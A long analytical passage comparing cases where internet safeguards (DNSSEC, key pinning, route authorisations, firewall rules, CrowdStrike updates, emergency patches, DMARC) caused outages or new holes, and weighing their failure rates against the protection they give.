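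Cloudflare first attached a warning to its DNS answers during the .al outage. DNS already had numbered codes for extra information about an answer, and Babak Farrokhi of Quad9 had proposed a new one to disclose a negative trust anchor. Cloudflare's engineers co-authored the proposal with him. During the outage, a lookup of google.al returned the address, a code indicating that no key matched the fingerprint, and code 33, which means the resolver had applied a negative trust anchor. Cloudflare sends code 33 with every answer under an anchor, even for names that never used DNSSEC, because the override covers the whole zone.

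The code lets software detect an override that was previously hidden, but few users will see it because web browsers display it only if their developers choose to. When Cloudflare wrote about the code, one diagnostic tool recognised it by name, and the developers of Unbound, a widely used resolver program, were reviewing a change to support it. The warning also lasts only as long as the anchor. Cloudflare removed its anchor the day after the outage because .al no longer had a fingerprint in the root, and after that lookups gave no sign that .al had recently been a protected zone.

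### Slack's withdrawal

Slack, a workplace messaging service, tried to sign its main domain with DNSSEC in September 2021, partly to meet FedRAMP, the US government's security requirements for cloud services. Slack's *The Case of the Recursive Resolvers* (2021) describes careful preparation. The team had worked on DNSSEC for four months, had already signed its other important domains without trouble, and had monitors around the world checking lookups through several public resolvers.

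Slack's team enabled signing on 7 September and reversed it when customers lost access, but the outage turned out to be the fault of an American internet provider. The team tried again the next day. Some resolvers then began to apply a rule about DNS records more strictly and rejected part of Slack's existing configuration. Slack stopped signing and the problem soon disappeared. In both attempts, the team stopped before publishing Slack's key fingerprint in the .com zone, which makes resolvers require valid signatures.

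On 30 September the team signed the domain again, ran its tests, waited three hours and published the fingerprint. The monitors showed success. Soon after, some users reported that they couldn't connect.

The cause was a bug in Route 53, the Amazon service that ran Slack's DNS. Slack used a wildcard, a single record that supplies the address for every name under slack.com that has no record of its own, including app.slack.com. Devices often request both an IPv4 address and one in the newer IPv6 format, but Slack had only IPv4 addresses. Route 53 correctly returned signed proof that there was no IPv6 address. The proof should also have listed the types of record that did exist, but Route 53 omitted the IPv4 record. Some resolvers, including Google's, reuse such proofs to answer later requests. After one device requested an IPv6 address, other users of the same cache could receive the answer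 that there was no IPv4 address either.

None of the domains Slack had signed earlier had a wildcard, so months of successful deployment had not tested this case. Slack admits it should have tried a domain with a wildcard first.

Slack's team removed the fingerprint of slack.com's signing key from .com, and for nearly an hour nothing improved. It then removed the signatures, which made the outage much worse. .com sets a 24-hour storage period for fingerprints, which Slack could not change, but the team believed, based on expert advice, that resolvers did not store them. Resolvers that still held the fingerprint required signatures that no longer existed, so they rejected every name under slack.com. Removing the signatures had worked earlier in the month only because no fingerprint had been published.

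Slack asked internet providers and resolver operators to delete their stored copies of the fingerprint. Most users recovered within hours, but customers of some smaller resolvers had to wait for those copies to expire. Slack says the outage lasted 24 hours and affected less than 1% of its online users.

The haste in this case came mostly after the deployment. Bill (2021), in *slack.com bogus*, forwarded a message from Peter van Dijk of PowerDNS, a maker of DNS software, who thought the incident looked like "a failed attempt to sign, plus a panic withdraw". "Panic" is a little unfair, because the team had waited nearly an hour and taken advice. But it did remove the signatures before it understood the original fault, to rule out DNSSEC as a cause. It made the change through a tool that managed its settings automatically, so it never saw the warning that Amazon's control page displays at that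 step.

DNSSEC lacks the quick withdrawal that, in theory, makes it safer to deploy a safeguard early. An operator can delete the fingerprint in minutes, but other people's resolvers keep their copies until they expire, and the signatures can't be safely removed before then. For Slack, waiting would have meant leaving the Route 53 bug active for up to a day.

Defenders of DNSSEC blamed the companies. Donnerhacke (2022), in *Slack Engineering Blog*, attributed the incident to incompetence by both Slack and Amazon, and argued that DNSSEC had merely exposed a configuration that was already invalid. Both did make mistakes, but Slack had prepared for months and used one of the largest DNS providers in the world. If Slack can fail this way, smaller organisations probably can too, and the likelihood of such mistakes is a drawback of using DNSSEC.

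Resolver operators disagreed about how much help to offer. In a discussion among network engineers, Bill (2021) wrote that his service had deleted its stored copies once Slack had fixed the problem, but had not installed a negative trust anchor. He called this "the right balance of carrot and stick". If resolvers immediately override every failure, site operators have less reason to maintain their signatures properly. In this case, however, the failure mainly hurt Slack's users, who had not made the mistake.

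### Key pinning and the sites that locked out their visitors

Browser makers removed another safeguard, HTTP Public Key Pinning, because it was too risky. When a browser opens an encrypted website, it checks a certificate that links the site's name to a public key. Hundreds of organisations, called certificate authorities, can each issue a certificate for any site, and an attacker who obtains a false one from any of them can impersonate that site. Key pinning, standardised in 2015, let site operators instruct browsers to accept only certain keys for their site for a set period.

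The browser enforced this instruction even if the site's owner later made a mistake. Biilmann's *Be Afraid Of HTTP Public Key Pinning (HPKP)* describes how Smashing Magazine, a site for web designers, became unavailable to most visitors from 21 to 25 October 2016. Its pins restricted browsers to three listed keys for a year. When the site's certificate was about to expire, the staff created a new one with a new key and added that key to the list.

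Returning visitors' browsers still had the old list, so they rejected the new certificate and never received the new list that would have approved it. The staff could not return to the old certificate because it had expired. The fix was to get a new certificate for one of the old keys, which works only if the owner has kept them.

Biilmann concluded that pinning was never worth the risk for a site that mainly publishes articles, because the attack it prevents is rare and difficult, while a lockout can last for months. He allowed that a bank or a site for whistleblowers might decide differently. This reasoning matches the formula for net harm, weighing a small expected loss from attacks against a very damaging outage. A shorter pinning period would have limited the outage but also the protection, because a browser would accept a false certificate again once its pins expired.

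Biilmann mentions that security-rating sites encouraged site owners to add pins and that his own company's clients often asked how to do it, but he doesn't say that Smashing Magazine was in a hurry. Adding pins took one line, but using them safely required a plan for storing and replacing keys over several years. Some owners may have added pins without such a plan, which would be hasty in the sense that they hadn't prepared.

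Pinning also endangered sites that had never used it. An attacker who briefly controlled a site, or obtained a false certificate for it, could send visitors pins for the attacker's own keys. Once the owner regained control, those visitors' browsers would reject the genuine site. In *I'm giving up on HPKP*, Helme, a security researcher who had published guides and tools for pinning, called one version of this attack "RansomPKP" because the attacker could demand money for the keys.

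Several supporters of key pinning lost confidence in it. Ristic (2016), in *Is HTTP Public Key Pinning dead?*, wanted it to succeed but feared that it was too difficult and too dangerous to use. A year later, The Register's *RIP HPKP* (2017) reported that Google had abandoned the technology it once championed. Palmer (2017), in *Intent To Deprecate And Remove*, proposed removing it from Google's Chrome browser because site owners found it hard to choose a reliable set of keys and could make their sites unusable. He cited Helme's August 2016 count, which found pins on only 375 of the million most popular sites. Palmer also raised the risk of hostile pinning, though he knew of no confirmed or even rumoured case.

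Chrome dropped the feature in January 2019. In November that year, Keeler (2019) announced in *intent to unship* that Mozilla was disabling it in Firefox because it had proved "too dangerous to use".

Some replies to Palmer's proposal raised good objections. The commenter jbash thought two years was far too short a trial for a technology that might need 10 or 15 to catch on. Palmer's main alternative was Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs in which site owners can look for certificates they didn't request. Commenters objected that a log reveals a false certificate only after somebody has issued it, and that nobody watches the logs for small sites. Pinning would have blocked the certificate at once. Phillip Hallam-Baker also doubted that the logs covered the same dangers, but he wasn't surprised that few sites had adopted pinning. He wrote that most sites would suffer far more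 from losing the ability to publish than from losing confidentiality.

Keeler preferred a DNS record that lists the authorities allowed to issue certificates for a site. Browsers don't check this record, so it cannot lock out visitors, but it also doesn't stop an authority that ignores it or that an attacker controls.

Browser makers kept pinning for some sites. Firefox still enforced a built-in list of keys for Mozilla's own sites and for Google, Facebook, Twitter, Dropbox and Tor, and Google planned to keep Chrome's built-in list for some time. Rick Byers, who took part in the Chrome discussion, was uneasy about keeping this protection for a few large sites while removing the version that anyone could use. One practical difference is that a browser maker can correct a built-in list with an update, but the owner of a locked-out site cannot correct the pins stored in its visitors' browsers.

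### How an attacker disconnected Orange España

On 3 January 2024, an attacker used a routing safeguard to cut off many customers of Orange España, Spain's second-largest mobile operator. Networks on the internet announce to each other which blocks of addresses they can deliver traffic to. Originally nobody could verify these announcements, called routes, so a network could attract another network's traffic by mistake or on purpose.

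Signed route authorisations address that problem. The holder of a block of addresses publishes a signed statement naming the network allowed to announce it. The statement can also limit how small a piece of the block that network may announce separately. Other networks compare each route with these statements. A route that matches one is valid. If statements exist for the block but none matches, many large networks reject the route. If no statement exists, they accept the route as before.

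Holders of internet addresses in Europe manage their authorisations through an account with RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates the addresses. According to APNIC's *Digging into the Orange España Hack* (2024), the attacker found Orange España's password, "ripeadmin", in a public collection of stolen credentials. Cartwright-Cox adds in *Signed but not secure* (2024) that the account did not require a second proof of identity.

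The attacker began with an experiment, publishing an authorisation at 09:42 UTC that named the right network but set the wrong size limit. This made many of Orange España's smaller routes invalid. Minutes later, further authorisations repaired all but one of them, and over four hours that route's reach fell to as little as 20% of the networks in the measurement.

The main attack came at about 14:20, when the attacker published authorisations naming an unrelated network for large blocks of Orange España's addresses. This made more than a thousand genuine routes invalid. Orange España's routes in circulation fell from about 9,200 to 7,400, and traffic stayed low until the company regained the account and published correct authorisations shortly before 18:00. IMDA's *Credential leak leading to BGP attack* (2024), a Singapore government advisory, reports that the outage lasted about three hours.

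In its emergency repair, Orange España set the size limits too strictly, so more than a thousand of its smaller routes remained invalid until 8 January. This did not interrupt service, because larger valid routes covered the same addresses. The hurried repair was clearly worthwhile, since it ended the outage and left only minor corrections to make.

APNIC, the registry for the Asia-Pacific region, published an article firmly defending route authorisations. It argues that they no more caused the outage than a router would if an attacker stole its password and switched off its connections. The comparison is fair as far as the remedy goes, because a better password and a second login step would have stopped this attacker, while giving up route authorisations would leave networks open to false announcements.

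But the safeguard did increase the damage a stolen password could do. If no network had checked authorisations, the attacker could not have used them to make other networks reject Orange España's routes. According to the article, so many networks now check that the reach of an invalid route falls by half or more. A false authorisation therefore does more damage as more networks check.

Orange España had apparently never used its account to create an authorisation before that day, although other parts of the Orange group had created some on its behalf. A network can therefore be vulnerable to this attack even if its operator never chose to use the safeguard, much as hostile pinning threatened sites that had never pinned a key. The operator also has to protect an account that its staff may rarely open.

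### KeyTrap

*The Harder You Try, The Harder You Fail* (2024) described KeyTrap, a flaw in DNSSEC that could have stopped lookups on a much larger scale. A single packet could increase a vulnerable resolver's work two-million-fold and stall some resolvers for as long as 16 hours. Everyone who depended on an affected resolver could not have looked up names, which for most people means being unable to use the internet. Some makers of DNS software called KeyTrap "the worst attack on DNS ever discovered".

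Because the weakness was in the DNSSEC standards, it affected software from several makers. An attacker could exploit it only on resolvers that checked signatures, so operators who had switched on validation to protect users from forgery had also exposed them to this attack.

The researchers reported the flaw confidentially on 2 November 2023 and worked with the makers on repairs. They also found weaknesses in some of the proposed patches and helped to fix them. ISC's *BIND 9 Security Release* credits Elias Heftrig, Haya Schulmann, Niklas Vogel and Michael Waidner with the discovery and thanks them for testing its fixes. ATHENE, the German research centre where they worked, presents the case as proof that security research can prevent attacks. The case at least shows that people can find and repair a serious flaw in a safeguard before it causes a known disaster. But the flaw had survived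 years of review and use, so DNSSEC's slow development had not been enough to remove it.

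## Urgent protective changes that caused outages or new holes

In most of the following cases, people chose to move fast, either because an attack was under way or because they had built a system to send out protective updates as quickly as possible. Few of the people behind the signing failures were rushing to stop an attacker.

### Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025

On 29 November 2025, the researcher Lachlan Davidson reported a serious flaw in React Server Components, software that prepares web pages on a site's server before sending them to visitors. The flaw let an attacker take control of a vulnerable server with a single request, without logging in. The Record's *Chinese hackers exploiting React2Shell bug impacting countless websites, Amazon researchers say* estimates that 6% of all websites use React, the wider family of tools that includes Server Components. The React team disclosed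 the flaw, nicknamed React2Shell, on 3 December and released a fix the same day.

Cloudflare (2025) deployed firewall rules against the flaw at 17:00 UTC on 2 December, before its disclosure, and set them to block matching requests rather than only record them. Cloudflare saw no attempted attacks before the disclosure but saw them within hours afterward, as did Amazon, according to CJ Moses, its head of security. Cloudflare's *React2Shell and related RSC vulnerabilities threat brief* reports 582 million requests that matched the rules by 11 December.

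Not all of the 582 million matches were attacks that would have succeeded. Several of the most common tools on Cloudflare's list are named after security companies or teams, which were presumably looking for vulnerable servers to repair. The Record reported that many of the published attack programs didn't work, and that the security firm Flashpoint had seen only "preliminary scanning". Still, a site owner who waited a week to see which attacks worked would have taken a large risk.

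Cloudflare's blocking rules could let part of a large request reach a site without inspection. The firewall held at most 128 KB of a request's contents in memory to inspect, while Next.js, a popular framework built on React, accepts up to 1 MB by default. Cloudflare's engineers began raising the firewall's limit to 1 MB.

They made this urgent change gradually, through their staged rollout system. During the rollout, they noticed that an internal tool for testing new firewall rules could not handle the larger size. Customers' traffic didn't depend on the tool and nobody needed it at the time, so they switched it off through a different system, which sends a setting to every server on the network within seconds.

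According to Cloudflare (2025), the test tool relied on a rule that made the firewall run a second set of rules. The engineers disabled that rule with a killswitch, a mechanism for quickly withdrawing a rule that causes problems. They followed the written procedure and had used the killswitch several times before, but never on this kind of rule. The software correctly skipped the rule, but then tried to read the results it would have produced and stopped with an error because there were none. This bug had been in the code for years.

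From 08:47 UTC on 5 December, websites that ran on an older version of Cloudflare's software and used its managed firewall rules returned an error page for almost every request. These sites accounted for about 28% of the web traffic Cloudflare handles. Elsewhere in the same post, Cloudflare says the outage affected nearly all customers, which doesn't fit the 28% figure. Customers on the older software who had not switched on the managed rules were unaffected.

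Staff received alerts at 08:50 and reversed the change at 09:11. Everything worked again a minute later, so nearly all of the 25 minutes were spent finding the cause and getting to the controls.

React2Shell justified raising the limit quickly, but not switching off a test tool everywhere at once. The blocking rules had already been running for more than two and a half days, and taking an hour to switch the tool off in stages would have delayed the larger limit by at most an hour. A trial on a few machines would have revealed the fault because, unlike the one at DENIC, it appeared as soon as the setting reached a server.

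That hour also might not have mattered much. Of the payloads in requests that Cloudflare's rules caught, 99% were no larger than 66.5 KB, well within the old limit, so the early attacks mostly didn't rely on size. The larger limit could still have been useful, because an attacker who knew about the gap could have used it deliberately, and the figures cover only requests that the rules recognised.

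### What the "Fail Small" plan changed

Cloudflare had suffered a longer outage less than three weeks earlier, on 18 November 2025. A faulty data file for the classifier that detects bots (automated visitors) brought down much of its network for about two hours and ten minutes. The file came from a routine automatic update sent through the same fast channel, so time pressure can't fully explain the December outage.

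Cloudflare's *Code Orange: Fail Small*, a plan published on 19 December 2025, identifies the near-instant release of settings and data files as the main thing the two outages had in common. Cloudflare released new software first to employees, then to growing shares of customers, starting with those who don't pay. Settings and data files skipped these stages, although a bad setting can stop a server as thoroughly as bad software. The plan acknowledges that near-instant changes are useful in many cases but says they are "rarely necessary".

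It promised three things by the end of March 2026:

- staged rollouts for every change of configuration, with automatic reversal if errors rise
- a review of how each system behaves when something it depends on fails
- emergency access for staff that still works during an outage

The third item is there because Cloudflare's own safeguards had prolonged both outages. Access controls kept engineers from reaching the tools they needed. In November, some customers also could not log in to change their settings, because the login page used Turnstile, Cloudflare's bot check, which was down too.

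Work on the plan then caused an outage of its own. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses to Cloudflare, and staff removed these by hand when a customer asked. Engineers wrote an automatic task to replace this risky manual step. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes how the task queried a database for blocks awaiting deletion but left out a value, so the database returned every block and the task started deleting them all.

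The task had withdrawn about 1,100 address blocks, a quarter of the total, when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Websites on those addresses became unreachable. Tuber and Trumic say the incident lasted 6 hours and 7 minutes, but their timeline, from 17:56 to 23:03 UTC, is an hour shorter. The engineers had tested the steps a customer would take, but not a task acting without a customer's request. Their test data also did not resemble the real data closely enough.

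The better checks that might have caught the error were still being built. The code had waited 15 days between its approval and its release, and Tuber and Trumic don't mention time pressure, so there is little reason to blame the deadline at the end of March. The incident shows that a programme for making changes safer itself requires changes, and people have to make the first ones without the protection it will later provide.

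Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026) announced on 1 May that the work was complete. A new system called Snapstone bundles configuration changes, releases them in stages, and automatically reverses them if it detects errors. If a server receives a file it can't read, it now keeps using the last good one. If there isn't one, it fails open or closed, depending on which the engineers judged less harmful for that product. Bot detection fails open, so during a fault visitors can still reach customers' sites, though some unwanted bots get through too.

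Cloudflare built emergency backup access to 18 important services and held a drill on 7 April with more than 200 staff. Mandatory coding rules now forbid the kinds of error that caused both outages, and AI reviewers check all new code against them.

The company says this work would have prevented the failures of November and December. That is believable, since both faults appeared immediately and a staged release would have stopped them early. But the plan promised staged rollouts for any configuration change, while the announcement says only that changes no longer go out instantly "in most cases".

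There is little outside evidence on whether Cloudflare has become more reliable. In September 2026, International Business Times Australia's *Cloudflare Down?* (2026) cited a tracking service that had counted 76 outages in 30 days across 49 of Cloudflare's components. Cloudflare replied that it was having no significant disruption. Both may be right, because such trackers count a one-minute fault in a single product as an outage. Cloudflare's plan targeted failures across the whole network, which were rare even before it, so a few months without one are weak evidence that the plan worked.

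### The PHP emergency of October 2026

Ten months after React2Shell, a similar emergency arose over two flaws in PHP, the programming language behind most websites. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, planned to release fixes on 21 October 2026 at 14:00 UTC and asked the companies it had told in advance to keep quiet until then, but the secret leaked. According to Fastly's *PHP2Shell*, the flaws' catalogue numbers were circulating on social media by the afternoon of 20 October, a security company accidentally published a video of a working attack that evening, and tools named after the flaws were scanning the web by 04:00 the next morning.

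Cloudflare (2026) deployed firewall rules for all customers by default before the public disclosure. These rules were harder to write than the ones for React2Shell. Fastly, which sells a competing firewall, explains that an attack contains no distinctive text to match, because it works by making a request fail at a specific moment. Cloudflare's rules therefore check the server's response as well as the request.

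Fastly's *CVEs and Good Corporate Citizenship* argues that such early protection can itself do harm. Anyone can send requests to a large network, see which ones it blocks, and work out what the rule detects. That gives attackers a description of the flaw while most site owners still have no fix, and it harms only people the firewall doesn't protect.

The argument is sound in principle, but it comes from a competitor that released its own protection later. In this case, the damage is hard to attribute to anyone's firewall rule because attackers also had the leaked numbers and the video, and Amazon found one attempted attack from 17 October, before either had come out. Delay also had a downside. *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* (Corvin, 2026) reports that attackers went on to compromise 24 firewalls and reach a network linked to the US government.

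According to TechRadar's *AWS says hackers tried to exploit PHP security issues days before fix*, many government, education and health websites shut down as a precaution until the fix came out. An offline site can't be broken into, but its visitors lose the same access that an attack might have taken away. Shutting down made more sense for a school's website, which can close for a day with little harm, than for a hospital's appointment system. The public attack programs were unreliable at first because a standard protection that shuffles the contents of memory interfered with them, but the people who closed their sites on 20 or 21 October could not have known that.

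### CrowdStrike's update of 19 July 2024

CrowdStrike sells Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. Part of it runs in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where it can detect most of what happens on the machine and start before most hostile software. A serious error in an ordinary program closes only that program, but one in the kernel can crash the whole computer.

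Falcon receives two kinds of update. CrowdStrike releases new versions of the software to its own staff first, then to early adopters, then to everyone, and customers may choose to stay one or two versions behind. It sent the other kind, Rapid Response Content, to all customers at once. This content consists of files of patterns for the software to look for, and CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) says it exists to respond to new threats "at operational speed".

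The fault began in February 2024, when CrowdStrike added a new type of pattern for detecting attacks that misuse the channels through which Windows programs communicate. According to CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024), the definition of the new type listed 21 input fields, but the code on customers' computers supplied only 20, and the mismatch stayed hidden for five months.

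The mismatch did no harm as long as the 21st field contained a wildcard, which accepts any value, so the software never checked that field. All the tests had a wildcard there, as did the four sets of patterns that CrowdStrike released in March and April, and their success made the new type look safer than it was.

At 04:09 UTC on 19 July, CrowdStrike released two more sets, one of which required a particular value in the 21st field. An automatic validator had passed the file because it relied on the definition, which specified 21 values. When the software on customers' machines tried to read a 21st value, it went past the end of the list into memory it was not supposed to access and crashed Windows.

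CrowdStrike withdrew the file at 05:27, after 78 minutes, but this helped only computers that had not yet received it. Falcon starts early when a computer boots, so many machines crashed again every time they restarted, and technicians had to repair them one by one. It took ten days for about 99% of the Windows machines running Falcon to come back online.

TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* reported Microsoft's estimate that the update hit 8.5 million Windows devices, less than 1% of the total. That percentage understates the harm, because the customers included airlines and hospitals. Parametrix, a company that models and insures the risk of cloud outages, used a model to estimate that the 500 largest American companies, excluding Microsoft, had direct losses of $5.4 billion. Delta Air Lines, which cancelled about 7,000 flights, claimed losses of about $500 million, but it was seeking compensation,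 and CrowdStrike responded that Delta itself was responsible for recovering more slowly than its competitors.

Nobody has published a comparable estimate of the attacks Falcon prevents. The American government estimated that NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through company networks in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage worldwide. If products like Falcon prevent one such event every few years, they may well be worth an outage like the one on 19 July. It is unknown whether they do, and customers could have had most of the protection without the outage.

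CrowdStrike says it released the file "as part of regular operations", to gather information about possible new techniques, so it was not responding to an emergency. The evidence for haste is that it released the file without further trials. The review gives three reasons for this decision, which are the stress test in March, the success of earlier releases, and trust in the validator. Sagan warned about this kind of reliance on a backup, and in this case the validator shared an error with the file it was checking.

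Rapid release had become standard policy, even for updates that could have waited. A trial on a few hundred machines would have caught this fault within minutes, and delaying a file meant for gathering information would have reduced customers' protection very little. Skipping the trial was a mistake, whether or not it counts as haste.

CrowdStrike made most of its repairs within a month. It corrected the number of fields, made the software check the length of the list before reading it, and changed the validator. It began releasing pattern files in stages, pausing at each stage to look for crashes, and let customers decide when to receive them. Two outside firms began reviewing the code. In 2025 Microsoft began requiring security companies in its partner programme to release updates gradually, and it started a private trial of a way to run their products outside the kernel.

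Cloudflare's outages closely resemble CrowdStrike's. Both companies tested their software and released it in stages, but exempted the files that control it because these were "configuration" and had to be deployed quickly. CrowdStrike published its analysis in August 2024, more than a year before Cloudflare's network failed for the same reason.

### A defence that made an attack worse

On 30 July 2024, attackers sent a flood of junk traffic to Azure Front Door, the service through which many websites and Microsoft's own products reach their users. An automatic defence took over and customers hardly noticed the attack itself, but most of the disruption came afterwards. Microsoft said in its first account that an error in its defences had made the attack's impact worse.

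Microsoft gave a more specific account in its later review. While the defence is active, the network sends traffic through filtering equipment. When the flood ended, the network had to return to its normal routes, but a power failure kept one European site from updating its own. This caused harm only because an older configuration error sent traffic from outside Europe through the same equipment, which became congested. Users had trouble connecting for about eight hours, though Microsoft had resolved most of the impact within two and a half.

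The first repair had side effects. Microsoft tried the corrected version in Asia and Europe before using it in the Americas, a staged rollout in the middle of an emergency. Nothing Microsoft published about the original fault suggests that anyone had built the defence in a hurry. It was a long-established system that encountered an unlucky combination of faults, the kind of accident Perrow described.

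### Repairs that opened new holes

An outage at least announces itself. Two well-known emergency repairs worked as intended against the original flaw and quietly opened another.

In December 2021, researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, Java software that records events and is built into a huge number of other programs. Attackers could use the flaw to take over a vulnerable server over the internet, and attacks began within hours. Many companies didn't know which of their programs contained Log4j. Within days, Amazon released a hot patch, a tool that searched a server for running Java programs and repaired each one without a restart.

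Researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks soon found that Amazon's hot patch ran with full control over the server and did not restrict the programs it started. Cloud servers commonly hold many containers, which keep one customer's or team's software separate from another's. With the hot patch installed, a malicious program in one container could escape and take over the whole server, even if the server had no Java software on it. Amazon released the final corrected versions in April 2022.

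Amazon was probably still right to hurry. Log4Shell let in remote attackers, while the new holes helped only an attacker who already had a program running on the machine. In the net harm formula, V rose by less than S·L. The tradeoff worsened as companies installed proper fixes for Log4j, because the hot patch protected them from less and less while its holes stayed open until somebody updated or removed the tool.

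Meltdown was a processor flaw that let one program read memory belonging to others. Researchers told Intel about it in June 2017, and the industry agreed to disclose it on 9 January 2018. Details leaked, so the companies disclosed it on 3 January and released some fixes early.

Microsoft's Meltdown patch for 64-bit Windows 7 blocked the attack but also gave every program access to a central table of memory addresses that should have been restricted to the kernel. In March 2018 the Swedish researcher Ulf Frisk showed that any program on a patched computer could read all of the machine's memory, thousands of times faster than Meltdown allowed, and could also change it. Microsoft released an emergency fix on 29 March.

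For almost three months, an administrator who installed the January update was worse off than one who didn't, even though every report would have listed the updated computers as protected. An administrator who followed the advice of Beattie and colleagues to wait 10 or even 30 days would still have installed the faulty version. Releasing the update six days later, as originally planned, might not have prevented the error either, since Microsoft had known about Meltdown for months and has not said when the error entered the code.

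### Yahoo's email policy, and trying a rule before enforcing it

In April 2014 Yahoo changed one word in a public DNS record and disrupted mailing lists around the world. Email was designed without any check on the sender's address, so anybody can forge a message from a Yahoo user. Spammers were doing so on a large scale, using stolen address books to target people who knew the supposed sender.

DMARC lets the owner of an email domain tell other providers what to do with messages that forge the domain's address. The owner signs its mail or sends it from listed servers, and publishes one of three policies for messages that fail both checks: deliver them and send reports, treat them as suspicious, or reject them. Yahoo switched its policy to rejection.

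A mailing list sends each member's message to all the others, usually under the original author's address. The message now comes from the list's server, and if the list has added a footer or a subject tag, the signature no longer matches. Gmail and other providers that followed Yahoo's instruction therefore rejected every list message written by a Yahoo user as a forgery. Many lists treated the repeated rejections as a sign that the recipients' addresses were dead and dropped those subscribers, including people who had never used Yahoo.

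John Levine, an email specialist, complained to the internet's main standards body that Yahoo had broken that body's mailing lists and everyone else's. Yahoo replied that forgeries of its users' addresses had nearly stopped, and estimated that the change affected about 30,000 legitimate sending services. AOL adopted the same policy within weeks. Neither company reversed the policy, and list operators eventually changed their software to replace the author's address with the list's.

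Yahoo could have started with the first policy, which blocks nothing. Other providers would have sent it daily summaries of the mail that failed the checks, including mail from mailing lists, and Yahoo could have seen how much legitimate mail it was about to block. The results probably wouldn't have been surprising, because email specialists already knew that DMARC caused problems for mailing lists. But the lists' operators lacked notice, and a few months of announced report-only operation would have given them time to adapt. Forgeries would have kept harming Yahoo's users and their friends during those months, whereas Yahoo's choice shifted the harm to people who weren't its customers.

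Report-only modes are now common in other safeguards. Cloudflare's firewall has one called "log", which lets staff see which legitimate requests a rule would have stopped before the rule starts blocking. Cloudflare's *Updated PII detection for AI Security for Apps* (2026), part of a changelog, records a new rule against database attacks that moved from "log" to "block" on 1 September 2026. Cloudflare's *WAF Release* (2026) lists an emergency rule of 14 October that went straight to "block" because attackers were already using the flaw.

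This division makes sense because a rule in report-only mode stops no attacks, so a trial does little harm before an attack but delays protection during one. Such trials are good at finding false positives but poor at finding crashes, because software that only records a match may never run the code that blocks a request. The rule that brought down Cloudflare in December 2025 was part of a system for trying out rules without enforcing them.

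### The cases side by side

The table compares these cases with the signing failures, mostly using the operators' own figures. *Cloudflare reveals what's behind major internet outages* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that resolvers rejected every .de lookup for several hours, but this is an overstatement because some lookups could still be answered from stored records. "No" in the last column means only that nobody has published evidence of time pressure. Most of these accounts come from the organisations at fault, which may be more willing to report a gap in their testing than a decision to skip it.

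| Case | Preparation | How the mechanism failed | Duration and reach | Attack it was meant to stop | Is haste documented? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smashing Magazine's key pins, 2016 | Not known | Browsers rejected the site's new certificate | Four days, most visitors | Impersonation with a false certificate | No, but the owners had no plan for replacing keys |
| Slack, 2021 | Four months | A supplier's bug, then signatures withdrawn too early | 24 hours, under 1% of online users | Forged DNS answers | Only in the withdrawal |
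| Orange España, 2024 | None by the company itself | An attacker published false route authorisations | About three hours, many customers | False route announcements | No |
| KeyTrap, 2024 | Years of standards work | Checking signatures could exhaust a resolver | No known outage | Forged DNS answers | No |
| .de, 2026 | Tests, an audit and parallel running | Signatures did not match the published key | About three hours, many .de names | Forged DNS answers | No |
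| .al, 2026 | Not known | Key replaced without updating the root | About five hours, then no DNSSEC protection | Forged DNS answers | No, though the repair looks improvised |
| Yahoo's email policy, 2014 | Not known | Providers rejected legitimate list messages | Lasted until lists changed their software; about 30,000 services | Forged Yahoo addresses | Partly: forgeries were under way |
| Windows 7 Meltdown patch, 2018 | Months | Opened all memory to every program | Almost three months, patched 64-bit machines | Reading other programs' memory | Early release, but no proven link to the error |
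| Log4j hot patch, 2021 | Days | Let programs escape from containers | About four months, servers with the tool | Takeover through Log4j | Yes |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | Five months for the pattern type | Crashed Windows | 78 minutes of release, days of repair; 8.5 million devices | New attack techniques on Windows | No emergency; instant release was policy |
| Azure, 2024 | Long-established defence | Traffic stayed on a congested detour | About eight hours, some customers worldwide | Floods of junk traffic | No |
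| Cloudflare, December 2025 | Days | Disabling a test tool exposed an old code error | 25 minutes, about 28% of its web traffic | Takeover through React | Yes, though the instant channel was also used routinely |

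## How often internet protections fail, and how much they protect

Almost all the cases in the table became public because something broke, so they can't show how often safeguards fail. Suppose 10,000 organisations adopt a safeguard, 20 of them have an outage, and five publish a report. A reader finds five reports of outages and nothing about the 9,980 organisations that had none. Some of those 9,980 may have a safeguard that has never worked, without anyone noticing. To estimate a failure rate, researchers have to start with a whole population, or a representative sample of one, and count the successes as well as the failures.

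### Users protected and users locked out

In *Measuring the Practical Impact of DNSSEC Deployment* (2013), Lian, Rescorla, Shacham and Savage measured how often DNSSEC fails and how much it protects. They tested more than 500,000 devices around the world by buying online advertisements that ran a small script in the viewer's browser. The script tried to load content from an unsigned name, a correctly signed name and a name with a deliberately broken signature.

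| Name | Share of attempts that failed |
|---|---|
| Unsigned | about 0.8% |
| Correctly signed | about 1.0% |
| Broken signature | about 2.7% |

Some attempts fail for ordinary reasons, such as a viewer closing the page, and the failure rate for the unsigned name measures those. The extra 0.2 percentage points for the correctly signed name represent people whom DNSSEC locked out even though the signatures were valid. Signed answers are larger, and some resolvers and network equipment of the time handled large answers badly, which probably explains most of these failures. The further 1.7 points for the name with the broken signature represent people whose resolvers checked signatures and would have rejected a forgery.

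Lian and colleagues concluded that signing a domain cut off about one user, usually in Asia, for every ten it protected. (The rounded rates above give a ratio nearer to one for every eight.) A user who is cut off loses the site every day, while a protected user benefits only if an attacker forges an answer. If losing the site costs a visitor $100 a year, signing does more good than harm only if forgeries would otherwise cost each protected visitor more than about $10 a year on average. A bank might have met that condition in 2013, but most websites probably did not.

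Many more people now use resolvers that check signatures. Hoffman's 2026 draft cites an estimate that about a third of queries worldwide are checked. In Africa the share has reached 53%, with Ghana near 98% and Nigeria around 60%, according to figures from ICANN, the coordinator of the internet's names, in CircleID's *DNSSEC Validation Climbs Across Africa Ahead of Root Key Rollover*. If signing still locked out 0.2% of users and protected a third, it would protect more than 150 users for each one it locked out.

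The same growth means that mistakes affect more people. An outage like the one at .de would have affected fewer than 2% of the users in the 2013 experiment. In Ghana today, it would affect nearly everybody whose resolver had no stored copy of the answer.

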